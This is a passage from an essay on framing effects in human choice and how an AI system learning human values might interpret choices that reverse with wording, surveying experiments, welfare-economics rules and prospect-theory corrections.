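The argument that framing effects are mistakes starts from the inconsistency in people's answers. If someone cares only about the consequences and her answer changes with the wording alone, at least one of her answers doesn't match her preference.

Each student saw only one wording, so nobody in the experiment visibly contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of people would change their answer with the wording, since 72% chose the certain programme under one wording and only 22% under the other. The true figure could be as high as 94%, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in these percentages. For the lung-cancer question, the minimum is 26%.

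Tversky and Kahneman compared framing effects to changes in how mountains look as you walk. If two peaks seem to change in relative height, you know that some of your impressions are wrong, even if you can't tell which. But they acknowledged that preferences have no equivalent of a peak's true height. They thought people would want their preferences not to depend on the frame, but for the disease problem they found it "not obvious which preferences should be abandoned".

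Another of their experiments contains a framing effect that almost anyone would call a mistake. They asked 150 students to make two decisions together. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the certain loss, which give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, $10 better in each case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined odds and amounts to another group of 86, all of them chose the better combination. In a version of the two-decision problem with smaller stakes and real payments, 60% still chose the worse one.

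Those students wanted more money and failed to add. That explanation doesn't fit the disease problem, where both programmes save 200 people on average and a sensible person could choose either. Calling the reversal there a mistake requires assuming that respondents took both wordings to describe the same facts and that they had a single ranking of the programmes to report. Critics have attacked both assumptions.

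### What people take the words to mean

Speakers usually have a reason for describing something one way rather than another. In experiments that Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson published in 2003, people tended to call a cup half empty if it had been full, and half full if it had been empty. Listeners correctly guessed the cup's history from the description. Speakers made similar choices when they described a medical treatment by its deaths or its survivors. Shlomi Sher and McKenzie later called this information leakage, because listeners can learn different things from logically equivalent wordings.

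Ruth might therefore hear "90 out of 100 live" as a sign that her doctor thinks well of surgery, and "10 out of 100 die" as a warning. She would then have different evidence in the two conversations, so she could reach different conclusions without being inconsistent. Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) argue that this kind of ordinary reasoning about what a speaker means best explains many framing effects.

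This seems right for many real conversations, but less so for the experiments. The physicians in the lung-cancer study presumably needed fewer hints about surgery than the patients did, yet the wording affected them just as much. The researchers who wrote the questions weren't recommending anything. A respondent who took the wording as advice may have reasoned sensibly and still ended up with a false belief, which is a mistake by the test Thoma takes from Bernheim. A value learner should correct for that belief but shouldn't conclude that the respondent is bad at choosing.

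The psychologist David Mandel suggests that respondents may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". Similarly, someone with $25 in her pocket isn't lying if she says she has $20. On this reading, the certain programme saves between 200 and 600 people, which is better than the gamble's average of 200. If respondents read the other version as "at least 400 people will die", between 400 and 600 people would die under the certain programme, which is worse than the gamble's average of 400. The popular answer would then be correct under both wordings for someone who wants to save as many people as possible.

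In experiments published in 2014, Mandel found that most people did read the numbers as minimums. The framing effect vanished when he wrote "exactly 200" and came back when he wrote "at least 200". In a later commentary, *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, Mandel (2022) concludes that different answers to two descriptions are no evidence of irrationality if the descriptions don't mean the same thing to the people reading them.

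DeKay's results suggest that ambiguity isn't the complete explanation. The effect persisted even when the description accounted for all 600 people, which leaves little reason to read "200" as "at least 200". Ambiguity probably explains part of the original 50-point gap. Researchers can easily remove the ambiguity by stating both parts of every outcome, such as how many people live and how many die, so there is little reason to leave a learner to guess.

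### Frames that bring up different reasons

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that framing effects can be rational even when people know that the options are the same. One of his examples is Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and his people, and he would rather fail his ships and his people than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. According to Bermúdez, each description brings out something that matters about the act, and Agamemnon isn't irrational for responding to both.

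*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Bermúdez's article in 2022 with 27 commentaries, many of them critical. An obvious objection is that Agamemnon can't kill Iphigenia under one description and spare her under another, so preferences between descriptions don't settle what he should do. One proposed repair is to read his preferences as holding only when other things are equal. On this reading, he prefers obeying the goddess to disobeying her, and he prefers sparing his daughter to killing her. These preferences are consistent, but he hasn't decided which matters more.

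Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, reach a similar view from decision theory. The rule that wording shouldn't affect choice assumes that a rational person has a complete ranking of her options, and they doubt that rationality requires this. They mention Sartre's pupil, who was torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If neither option is better by his own standards, a description that reminds him of his mother could settle his choice without causing him to make a mistake. This is close to Thoma's argument about the flats, with the frame determining which considerations get attention.

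There is some evidence that frames affect choices by changing which reasons people think of first. According to query theory, people decide by considering one option and then the other, and the order affects how many reasons they think of for each. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that when experimenters changed the order, the effect of the frame fell from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. So more than half of the effect seems to depend on which reasons come to mind first. An AI system that only ever learned the reasons someone happened to think of first would be a poor guide to her values.

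Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, argues that moral reasons may lie behind the reversals in many of the classic experiments, as well as dilemmas like Agamemnon's, though it isn't obvious that a questionnaire about an imaginary disease has similar depth. A respondent who reads about 400 certain deaths might, for instance, object to knowingly abandoning those people, and think less about this when the question mentions only the people she saves. But if she would object just as strongly once someone reminded her of the 400, the second wording hid a value she already held.

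A frame can also change what an outcome feels like. Tversky and Kahneman mention that the credit-card industry wanted shops to call the higher card price the normal price and offer a discount for cash, because customers resent a surcharge more than they miss a discount. If the resentment is real, a customer who avoids a surcharge is avoiding something unpleasant, and an AI shopping assistant should take that into account. This defence doesn't apply to the disease problem, because the people who live or die never see how the options were worded.

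### Do people change their answers?

One way to find out whether people consider their own choices mistaken is to show them an argument against those choices and let them choose again. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky did this in 1974 with 29 people and imaginary gambles of the kind that had led Savage to break his own sure-thing principle. The principle requires people to ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they choose. People who had broken it read an argument for it, and people who had followed it read an argument against it. When they chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

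A much later repeat with 147 people and real payments had a similar result. Of the 60 people who had broken the rule, 32 followed it after reading the argument in its favour. But of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading the argument against it. The share of people breaking the rule was about 41% both before and after, so reflection didn't make the group more consistent.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a different design and reached a more favourable verdict on the standard rules. They asked 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them. One rule was that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should get A over C. Around 85% of people accepted each rule. The participants then made 33 choices between gambles for real money, picked because people often break the rules on them. People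 who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant where their choices conflicted with the rules they had accepted, and let them change either, both or neither.

People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts and gave up the rule in 13%. They left 37% of conflicts as they were, perhaps partly from fatigue. These rates varied widely between rules. The rule most relevant to framing is consistency, which requires anyone who picks one gamble over another to do so every time. People changed their choices in 79% of the conflicts with this rule, and nobody gave it up. They changed their choices in only 34% of conflicts with independence, a more abstract rule related to the one Savage defended. Most people seem to regard contradicting themselves as a mistake, but they are much less sure about the more abstract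 rules of decision theory.

The main objection is that people may change their answers to please the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to measure this by including deliberately bad rules, such as choosing C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% of people accepted these. When people accepted a bad rule and later resolved a conflict between it and their own choices, they sided with the rule 36% of the time, compared with 79% for the sensible rules. So there was some deference to the experimenter, but not enough to explain the main result.

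Their online experiment with 500 people is less reassuring. It tested independence and its opposite, a bad rule. People changed their choices to fit the bad rule in 31% of conflicts, the same rate as for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck think that online participants pay less attention and that independence is hard to understand. They may well be right, but then an inattentive person's revised answer is weak evidence of what she wants. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up independence, while high scorers were about equally likely to do either.

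Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design had favoured the standard rules, because they look good next to absurd ones and nothing in the design showed people why they might want to break them. They dropped the absurd rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and let all 237 participants review all their relevant choices together, whether or not there was a conflict. They also made it easy to compare what the two gambles would pay in each case. In one pair, the first gamble has slightly better odds overall, but there is a 20% chance that it pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who would hate to miss out on that money has a reason to choose the second gamble.

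Under these conditions, about 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify were intentional, and 30% were mistakes. Their version of consistency treats gambles with the same payoffs and probabilities as interchangeable. The 70% figure contradicts the 79% in the earlier experiment less than it might seem to, because two such gambles can still expose a person to different amounts of regret, so they aren't the same option for someone who cares about regret.

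All of these experiments used gambles for money, and most tested rules more demanding than the rule that wording shouldn't affect choices. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball came closer to testing framing in a survey about retirement savings. They asked people to make equivalent decisions under different frames, then pointed out the inconsistencies without mentioning any rule. Herweg and colleagues report that, on average, people revised their answers to make them consistent. I think this is decent evidence that many framing effects are mistakes by people's own standards, when they can see that nothing they care about differs between the frames.

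### Attitudes to risk, or trouble with sums?

A learner that relied on prospect theory might treat people's tendency to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses as part of their values. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, gives a reason to be wary of doing so. He asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and "mirrors" of those lotteries, such as 10% of $25. The mirror pays exactly $2.50 with no risk, but the payment is broken up to look like a lottery.

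People misvalued the mirrors in the same patterns as the lotteries, and often just as strongly. Those who showed these patterns most with mirrors also tended to show them most with lotteries. Attitudes to risk can't explain why someone would misvalue a guaranteed $2.50. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from difficulty valuing complicated options. If so, a learner that fits risk attitudes to lottery choices is partly recording people's trouble with arithmetic as a value.

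Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and attributed the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing experiment. They found that the 75% of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions drove the similarity. These participants chose plainly inferior options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. The research blog Data Colada added that Oprea never explains how complexity would produce these particular patterns.

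Oprea replied that his critics had exaggerated the confusion, and that his findings still hold on average among the people who made no errors. He also argued that the median is a poor summary of these data, because the valuations lean clearly towards the errors that prospect theory predicts. But a shared pattern can have more than one cause. People could misvalue mirrors because the values are hard to work out, and misvalue lotteries partly because they dislike risk. The disease problem also involves little arithmetic, so complexity looks like a weaker explanation there. Whoever is right, the dispute supports giving less weight to choices from people who misunderstood the task, and a designer can check for misunderstanding with a few comprehension questions.

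### What a learner can conclude

When a person's choice changes with how the options are described, an AI system learning her values should find out what she chooses once she understands that the options are the same.

| What happens when someone checks | What the change in her choice is evidence of | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the equivalence and withdraws one answer as a slip | Nothing about her values | Drop that answer and keep the other |
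| Her answers agree once she knows that the wording was arbitrary, or once the numbers are complete | What she believed about the options | Correct the belief and use her new answer |
| She understands the options and gives a good reason for each answer | Competing values that she hasn't ranked | Record both reasons and leave the options unranked |

The students who gave up $10 belong in the top row. A patient who mistook her doctor's phrasing for advice belongs in the middle row, and her choice is useful evidence of how much she trusts the doctor. Agamemnon belongs in the bottom row. People of all three kinds probably answer the disease problem, so a single correction applied to all of them would be wrong for many.

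A learner working from old data can't ask the person, so it has to judge from the circumstances. A slip is most likely when one option is better by a measure nobody disputes, such as price. A difference in belief is more likely when the person who chose the wording knew more than the person who heard it. If both options have serious advantages, as surgery and radiation do, the safest assumption is that the frame changed which advantages the person was thinking about. The learner then has evidence that Ruth cares about surviving for years and about not dying on the operating table, but no evidence of which matters more to her. With further assumptions, it may still be able to estimate her ranking from how other people choose under both frames.

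## What can be recovered from choices that change with the frame?

A learner that has Ruth's two conflicting answers could decline to rank the treatments. It could look at what patients prefer when their answers don't change with the wording. Or it could estimate how far the wording distorted Ruth's answers and correct for it. Economists have worked out all three approaches in detail, and the ones that give more definite answers require stronger assumptions.

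### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed the most cautious rule, under which option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the frame or the other options.

Suppose Ruth could also refuse treatment but never does under either wording. She picks surgery under one wording and radiation under the other, so the rule leaves those two unranked but ranks both above no treatment. A learner can conclude that she wants to be treated, but not which treatment she prefers. The rule works similarly for prices. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, imagines a man with two football tickets whose lowest selling price varies with the frame, from $50 to $60. An assistant acting for him should sell at $70 and refuse $40, but his choices don't determine what it should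 do at $55.

The rule never produces a cycle, in which x ranks above y, y above z and z above x. If it did, a person offered all three options couldn't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. She would choose nothing. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that she always chooses something, and that the learner knows what she would choose from any finite set of options under at least one frame. The same argument works for longer cycles.

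The woman choosing a flat in Thoma's example shows why the assumption about sets matters. She preferred D to C, E to D and C to E. If a learner has seen only those three choices, the rule reproduces her cycle. Now suppose she sees all three flats together and takes E. She has then chosen each of C and E when the other was available, so the rule no longer ranks those two and the cycle disappears. E still ranks above D, and D above C, so E is the only flat that nothing beats. A dataset of only pairwise comparisons doesn't contain this extra choice, so a learner that applies the rule to such data can still produce cycles.

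Bernheim also gives a reason to use this rule and no other. He asks for a ranking with three properties:

- It has no cycles.
- It puts x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available.
- It never implies that she could have done better than an option she chose, if she chose it in a setting that counts.

Only one rule has all three properties. If a different rule ranked surgery above radiation, even though Ruth once chose radiation when surgery was available, it would imply that she could have done better, which the last property forbids.

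The drawback is that extra frames can only remove rankings, so a learner may be able to conclude less the more ways it sees someone choose. Random slips make this much worse, because a single slip is enough to remove a ranking. Someone who picks the wrong option by accident 2% of the time has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 choices. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule approaches the ordinary economic one when every choice falls close to the best available option, but this doesn't help with slips that are rare and large. A learner working from real data would have to ignore reversals below some frequency, which its designer would have to choose.

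However, an unranked pair can matter less than it seems to. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov studied which default contribution rate is best for a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension, and found that the choice of frame made surprisingly little difference to the results. Workers act as if changing the default were very costly, while most explanations of this behaviour imply that the cost would look small in other frames. This disagreement has little effect on the results because a worker bears the cost only if she changes the default, and those who change it tend to act as if it costs them little.

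### Which choices to leave out

A designer who wants a sharper ranking can exclude some settings. Leaving out a setting can add rankings but never remove one, so the designer may be tempted to keep excluding choices until the rest agree. Bernheim and Rangel consider setting aside isolated choices that clash with an otherwise coherent pattern, but they note that any choice is coherent by itself, so it is hard to say how much a designer may drop. They would also exclude settings in which the person misunderstood the options. In one of their examples, someone picks x when he hears both options described and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been dark, his first choice is the better guide. Even without hard evidence, they would treat a setting as provisionally suspect if reasonable people agree that it is likely to confuse. Anyone who disagrees can check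 how far the conclusions depend on excluding it.

For Bernheim, a misunderstanding makes a choice a mistake only if the person would otherwise have chosen differently. He imagines Norma, who has looked inside a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She later misremembers what is in them and picks the yellow box. Her choice is a mistake if she would switch to the red box after looking again, but not if she would still choose the yellow box because she likes pears better.

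The designer only needs to know what Norma chooses when she isn't mistaken, and that she was mistaken about what was in the yellow box. To correct her original choice instead, a learner would need to know that she was expecting bananas and how much she likes them.

Questions with factual answers can provide evidence about which description of a choice misled someone. Bernheim compares an investment of $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days with a promise of $24 in 15 days. The two are worth the same to within a few cents. If someone would pay more for the promise, his choices depend on the description, but the difference doesn't show which description misled him. If he also fails a short test on compound interest, a designer has good grounds for ignoring what he would pay for the investment and relying on what he would pay for the promise.

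Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used pairs like this to test whether financial education improves people's decisions. Their lesson on compound interest changed what people would pay for the complicated investments in the expected direction, but their decisions were no better overall. People had responded to the lesson's motivational parts rather than its substance, and had changed their valuations indiscriminately. Training annotators may likewise move their answers in the right direction without making those answers better evidence.

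The test also rules out ignoring some choices that look like obvious mistakes. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that people buy less when shops display prices with the tax included, yet most shoppers they surveyed leaving the store knew about the tax. Bernheim concludes that the supposed mistake, overlooking the tax when it isn't on the label, has so far only been asserted. Shoppers might know the tax rate when asked but not think of it at the shelf, which would count as a misunderstanding. Or the tax-inclusive label might remind them that they are handing money to the government, which they may really dislike.

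Asking the person which of her choices should count doesn't avoid the problem because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, her answer is another choice, made at a particular time and in a particular frame. Someone might plan on Monday to skip dessert on Friday, and then order it. If a researcher asks her on Monday which choice to respect, she will probably say Monday's, but whether to favor her Monday point of view is what the researcher is trying to decide. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, her answer counts alongside her other choices and can't cancel an earlier one unless the designer decides that it should.

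If a person misunderstands nearly all of her choices, as someone with advanced dementia might, excluding those choices leaves no basis for inferring what she values. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that in such cases we use the choices of people who are similar in other ways but can still decide for themselves.

### Learning from people who don't switch

Most datasets record each person's choice under only one frame, so they don't show whose choices would change under another. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out how to learn what consistent choosers prefer without knowing who they are.

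They imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. If they have to opt out, 65% do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- **Frame separability:** what a customer prefers doesn't depend on the frame.
- **Frame exogeneity:** the frame a customer sees is unrelated to how she would choose, as when the company assigns frames at random.
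- **The consistency principle:** a customer who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- **Frame monotonicity:** the frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction. Here, nobody would share her data under opt-in but refuse under opt-out.

A customer who shares her data under opt-in has gone against the default. By the last assumption she would also share it under opt-out, so the 40% of customers who share under opt-in would share either way. Similarly, the 35% who refuse under opt-out would refuse either way. The other 25% go along with whatever the default is. So 75% of customers are consistent, and about 53% of those consistent customers (40/75) prefer to share.

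In general, let Y(1) be the proportion choosing option 1 under the frame that favours it, and Y(0) the proportion choosing it under the other frame. The share of consistent choosers who prefer option 1 is

$$\frac{Y(0)}{Y(0)+1-Y(1)}=\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.35}\approx 53\%$$

The same calculation works for the lung-cancer experiment, where 18% chose radiation under the survival wording and 44% under the mortality wording. On these assumptions, 18% would choose radiation under either wording and 56% would choose surgery under either. That makes 74% of respondents consistent, and 76% of those prefer surgery. The remaining 26% switch, as Ruth does. Even if they all preferred radiation, 56% of all respondents would still prefer surgery.

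A learner could also use these figures to decide how much a single answer should count. Someone who chooses surgery after hearing the mortality wording has gone against the frame, so the learner can take her answer at face value. If she chooses radiation, there is only a 41% chance (18 out of 44) that she would also have chosen it under the other wording. The learner could discount her answer accordingly, without deciding in advance which wording is normal.

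### When the assumptions fail

The consistency principle is the normative assumption here. The lung-cancer percentages would also fit people who value radiation more, if both wordings pushed them towards surgery. The principle rules this out by treating a choice that survives both wordings as a true preference. But people can make the same mistake under every frame that a researcher tries. Someone who neglects her future will stay out of a pension scheme whether she has to opt in or opt out, and a researcher using the method will conclude that she doesn't want a pension.

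Frame separability fails when the supposed frame changes what people want. In Goldin and Reck's example, people choose hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes their preferences, so it isn't a frame, and the difference between their choices doesn't need correcting.

The method is more robust to contrary people, who choose each option only when the frame favours the other. It wrongly counts half of any such people as consistent supporters of one option and half as consistent supporters of the other, which moves the estimate towards 50%. If 10% of the internet company's customers would share their data only when the default is not to, then 30% would share either way and 25% would refuse either way. The true share of consistent customers who would share is then 55%, while the method estimates 53%. Because the estimate stays on the same side of 50% as the true figure,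 an estimate above 50% is a lower bound.

### Why consistent people may be a poor guide

Suppose a quarter of the customers who follow the default would prefer to share their data. Together with the 40% who always share, they make up 46% of all customers. A company that kept only its consistent customers' answers would wrongly conclude that most customers prefer sharing, because most of the consistent ones do.

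Goldin and Reck express the gap with a covariance, a measure of how far two things go together:

$$\text{share of everyone}=\text{share of the consistent}-\frac{\text{cov}(\text{preference},\text{consistency})}{\text{proportion who are consistent}}$$

In this example, the covariance is the proportion of customers who are consistent and prefer sharing (0.40), minus what that proportion would be if the two were unrelated (0.46 × 0.75, or about 0.35), which comes to 0.053 before rounding. Dividing by 0.75 gives 7 percentage points, the difference between the 53% of consistent customers who prefer sharing and the 46% of all customers who do. If consistency were unrelated to preferences, the covariance would be zero and the consistent customers would be representative of all customers.

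There are good reasons to expect that what people want is related to how easily a frame sways them. People who care a lot about a decision are more likely to override the default, and one side may care more than the other. Education or income may also affect both preferences and susceptibility to framing. Removing inconsistent annotators from a dataset therefore risks removing a point of view along with the errors.

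Finding out requires changing how susceptible people are to the frame without changing what they want. Suppose the company gives some customers a simpler form, and 45% of them share under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. The proportion who choose consistently has risen from 75% to 95%. Of the additional 20 percentage points, 5 are customers who always share and 15 are customers who always refuse, so only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share. Slightly under half of all consistent customers (47%) now want to share. Goldin and Reck suggest that time pressure or mental load could also be used to vary susceptibility in experiments. The approach assumes that the simpler form makes nobody less consistent and changes nobody's preference.

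### The pension example

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that Madrian and Shea had studied. Until April 1998, new employees joined the firm's 401(k) only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. Participation was 49.1% under the old policy and 85.9% under the new one.

If all four assumptions hold, 49.1% of employees would enrol under either policy and 14.1% would stay out under either. So 63.2% would choose consistently, and 77.7% of them prefer to enrol. The firm didn't assign the policies at random, but employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics. Enrolment also rose in every demographic group, as would be expected if the default influenced everyone in the same direction.

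What the other 36.8% want depends on further assumptions.

| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three only, allowing for contrary people | 35.0% to 100% |
| All four | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and consistent employees are at least as keen to enrol as the rest | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and consistent employees want the same as the rest | 77.7% |
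| All four, and they want the same as others with similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| All four, and people follow the default when they have little at stake | 69.2% |

The second row gives a range because it assumes nothing about what the employees who follow the default want. The low end is the figure if none of them want a pension, and the high end is the figure if all of them do. The last three rows each add an assumption about what these employees want, so they give single numbers, from 69% to 78%.

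The assumption that consistent employees resemble everyone else looks wrong for this firm. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 percentage points more likely to prefer enrolment. An analyst who kept only the consistent employees would therefore give too much weight to well-paid people who wanted to enrol.

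To reach the estimate of 75.0%, Goldin and Reck grouped employees by their combination of pay, age, sex and race, and assumed that the inconsistent employees in each group had the same preferences as the consistent ones. Under this assumption, 70.9% of the inconsistent employees preferred to enrol.

The lowest estimate comes from a model in which overriding the default takes some effort, and people bother only if they care enough. The inconsistent employees, who follow whichever default they are given, are then close to indifferent, so they should split more evenly. A simplified version treats the whole firm as one group and assumes that the benefit of enrolling follows a bell curve. For 49.1% of people to be keen enough to sign up and 14.1% averse enough to opt out, 70% must benefit from enrolling. Goldin and Reck fitted a separate curve for each group and got 69.2% overall, with 56.1% of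 the inconsistent employees preferring to enrol.

Most young, low-paid employees preferred not to enroll, even among those who chose consistently. Their choices may have been sensible, because employees could keep the firm's contributions only if they stayed two years, and the groups least keen on enrolling were also the ones whose members most often left before then. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that short-sightedness could still explain part of the pattern, in which case the consistency principle would fail most badly for these employees.

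### Undoing the distortion with a model

A doctor whose patient is unconscious still has to rank the treatments. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes the formula behind the medical version of purification, for use when nobody can resolve the biases by talking with the patient again. Whether the formula recovers any of the patient's real preferences is disputed, and its arithmetic raises separate problems.

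Sam, an invented patient, has cancer of the larynx and may lose his natural voice. Before he fell unconscious, a researcher asked him to compare the certainty of living with artificial speech to a gamble in which he would either keep his normal voice or die at once. Sam said the two would be equally good if the gamble had a 90% chance of success. If death scores 0 and life with a normal voice scores 1, expected utility theory gives life with artificial speech a score of 0.90.

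Prospect theory gives a different reading. Sam treats the certain outcome as what he already has, so the gamble offers him a gain if it succeeds and a loss if it fails. If U is the score of artificial speech, the gain is 1 − U and the loss is U. Losses loom larger than gains by a factor λ (lambda). When the two prospects seem equally good, the gain and the loss balance:

$$w^+(p)\,(1-U)=\lambda\,w^-(1-p)\,U \quad\text{so}\quad U=\frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p)+\lambda\,w^-(1-p)}$$

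Here p is the 90% chance that Sam named, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights he gives to the chances of gaining and losing. If he weighted probabilities accurately and felt losses no more strongly than gains, U would equal p.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman published estimates that have become standard. They put λ at 2.25 and used this formula for the weights:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{c}}{\big(p^{c}+(1-p)^{c}\big)^{1/c}}$$

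with c equal to 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 90% chance of a gain then gets a weight of 0.712, and a 10% chance of a loss gets 0.170. The corrected score is

$$U=\frac{0.712}{0.712+2.25\times 0.170}\approx 0.65$$

According to the theory, Sam demanded good odds partly because he dreaded losing what he had, so his answer overstated how good he found artificial speech.

The correction can change Sam's treatment. Suppose surgery would give him an 80% chance of surviving with artificial speech, and radiotherapy would give him a 60% chance of surviving with his own voice. If artificial speech has a score of 0.90, surgery is worth 0.72 and radiotherapy 0.60. If the score is 0.65, surgery is worth only 0.52. Radiotherapy is better whenever the score is below 0.75.

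Bleichrodt and colleagues support their correction with an experiment. Researchers commonly ask questions like Sam's in two ways. They either fix the certain outcome and have the person name a probability, or fix the gamble and have the person name a certain outcome that would be equally good. The two methods should give the same scores but in practice don't, and the correction removed the discrepancies. This is a real success for the formula, but it doesn't establish that the corrected scores are right, because the two sets of answers could agree and still both be too low.

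Other tests are less encouraging. *The internal consistency of the standard gamble* compared five ways of adjusting answers to questions like Sam's and singled out one, a version of prospect theory that included loss aversion. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* used choices with real payments to revisit the kind of experiment on which the theory rests, and questioned whether the evidence is as strong as people claim. Several papers have also argued that loss aversion depends on context and disappears when the stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that these papers may have confused loss aversion with other parts of prospect theory.

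### What happens if the parameters are wrong?

The standard parameters are medians from 25 graduate students choosing between gambles for money. Sam may be quite different from those students, and he was thinking about his life rather than money. The treatment recommended for him depends on details that nobody measured.

| How the doctor reads Sam's answer of 0.90 | Score for artificial speech | Better treatment |
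|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | Surgery |
| Standard parameters | 0.65 | Radiotherapy |
| Standard weights, λ = 1.5 | 0.74 | Radiotherapy |
| Standard weights, no loss aversion | 0.81 | Surgery |
| Standard loss aversion, accurate weights | 0.80 | Surgery |
| Standard parameters, but he compares everything with death | 0.71 | Radiotherapy |
| Standard parameters, but he compares everything with his normal voice | 0.83 | Surgery |

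The last two rows change only Sam's reference point. If he thinks of himself as facing death, both living outcomes are gains, and his score is the weight on a 90% chance of a gain. If he thinks of himself as someone with a normal voice, everything else is a loss, and his score is 1 minus the weight on a 10% chance of a loss. Bernheim complains that economists can explain almost any pattern of choices by picking a convenient reference point, and here that pick could decide whether Sam has surgery.

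Knowing exactly how someone chooses might not be enough either. Bernheim describes people who behave as if each option had two scores, s and u. They rule out every option whose u is too low, then choose the one with the highest s from the rest. Perhaps u measures how much they like an option and s how noticeable it is, so they take the most noticeable option that is good enough. Or perhaps the reverse is true, and they take the option they like best among those they notice. Both accounts predict the same choices, but a learner that corrected for the wrong score would give people what is most noticeable rather than what they like most.

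A wrong parameter also does more damage than a missing one. When information is missing, Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves options unranked, so the doctor can see that she doesn't know enough. A correction with the wrong parameters gives her a precise number and no sign that it is wrong. She can protect Sam to some extent by repeating the calculation under every assumption she finds plausible. Surgery would have come out ahead in every row of the table if he had asked for a 99% chance of success, and radiotherapy would have if he had asked for 50%. At 90%, the result depends on which assumption she uses, so she needs to know more about Sam before the correction can help her.

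## Do very high stakes reveal values or distort them?

When Ruth chooses a treatment for her own cancer, she has strong reason to check the doctor's figures twice, but she may also be too frightened to follow them. An AI system learning human values should give choices more weight as the stakes rise if the added care affects those choices more than the fear does, and less weight if the fear has the larger effect.

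Researchers have tested whether very high stakes reveal or distort values by offering people very large sums of money. They can't ethically expose people to danger or threats in the same way, so a designer has to rely more on law and ethics in those cases. The 600 lives at stake in the disease problem are imaginary, so it has the weaknesses of any hypothetical dilemma, and respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Armstrong has suggested giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations, which is easier to defend for imagined disasters than for real money.

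### Does more money make people think better?

Economists who doubt that biases matter in real life often argue that people get things right when enough is at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then two more with a bonus for a correct answer. About half could earn 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30). The rest could earn 13,000, more than the median student's monthly income.

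All the questions had correct answers. For example, if 5 nurses take 5 minutes to measure the blood pressure of 5 patients, how long do 10 nurses need for 10 patients? The answer is 5 minutes, but many people say 10. Other questions tested whether students ignored how rare a disease is when they interpreted a positive test, whether an irrelevant number shifted their estimates towards it, and whether they knew which cards to turn over to check a rule.

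Students with the large bonus spent 39% longer on each question. On trick questions like the one about the nurses, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. Performance on the other tasks did not clearly improve, and error rates with the large bonus still ranged from 40% to 90%, depending on the task. Economists and students who forecast the results had expected the large bonus to raise performance by about a quarter compared with the small one.

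Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people resist a tempting first answer but doesn't give them a method they lack. In their data, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of getting it right. If Ruth doesn't know how to combine the odds of dying in surgery with the odds of dying later, she won't learn how just because she wants to live.

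But the students worked alone and in one sitting. Ruth may have a week to decide, a second doctor to ask and a sister who is a nurse. High stakes often lead people to seek this kind of help, and a learner can give her choice more weight if she got it. It shouldn't assume she did just because the decision is important.

### Does pressure make people worse?

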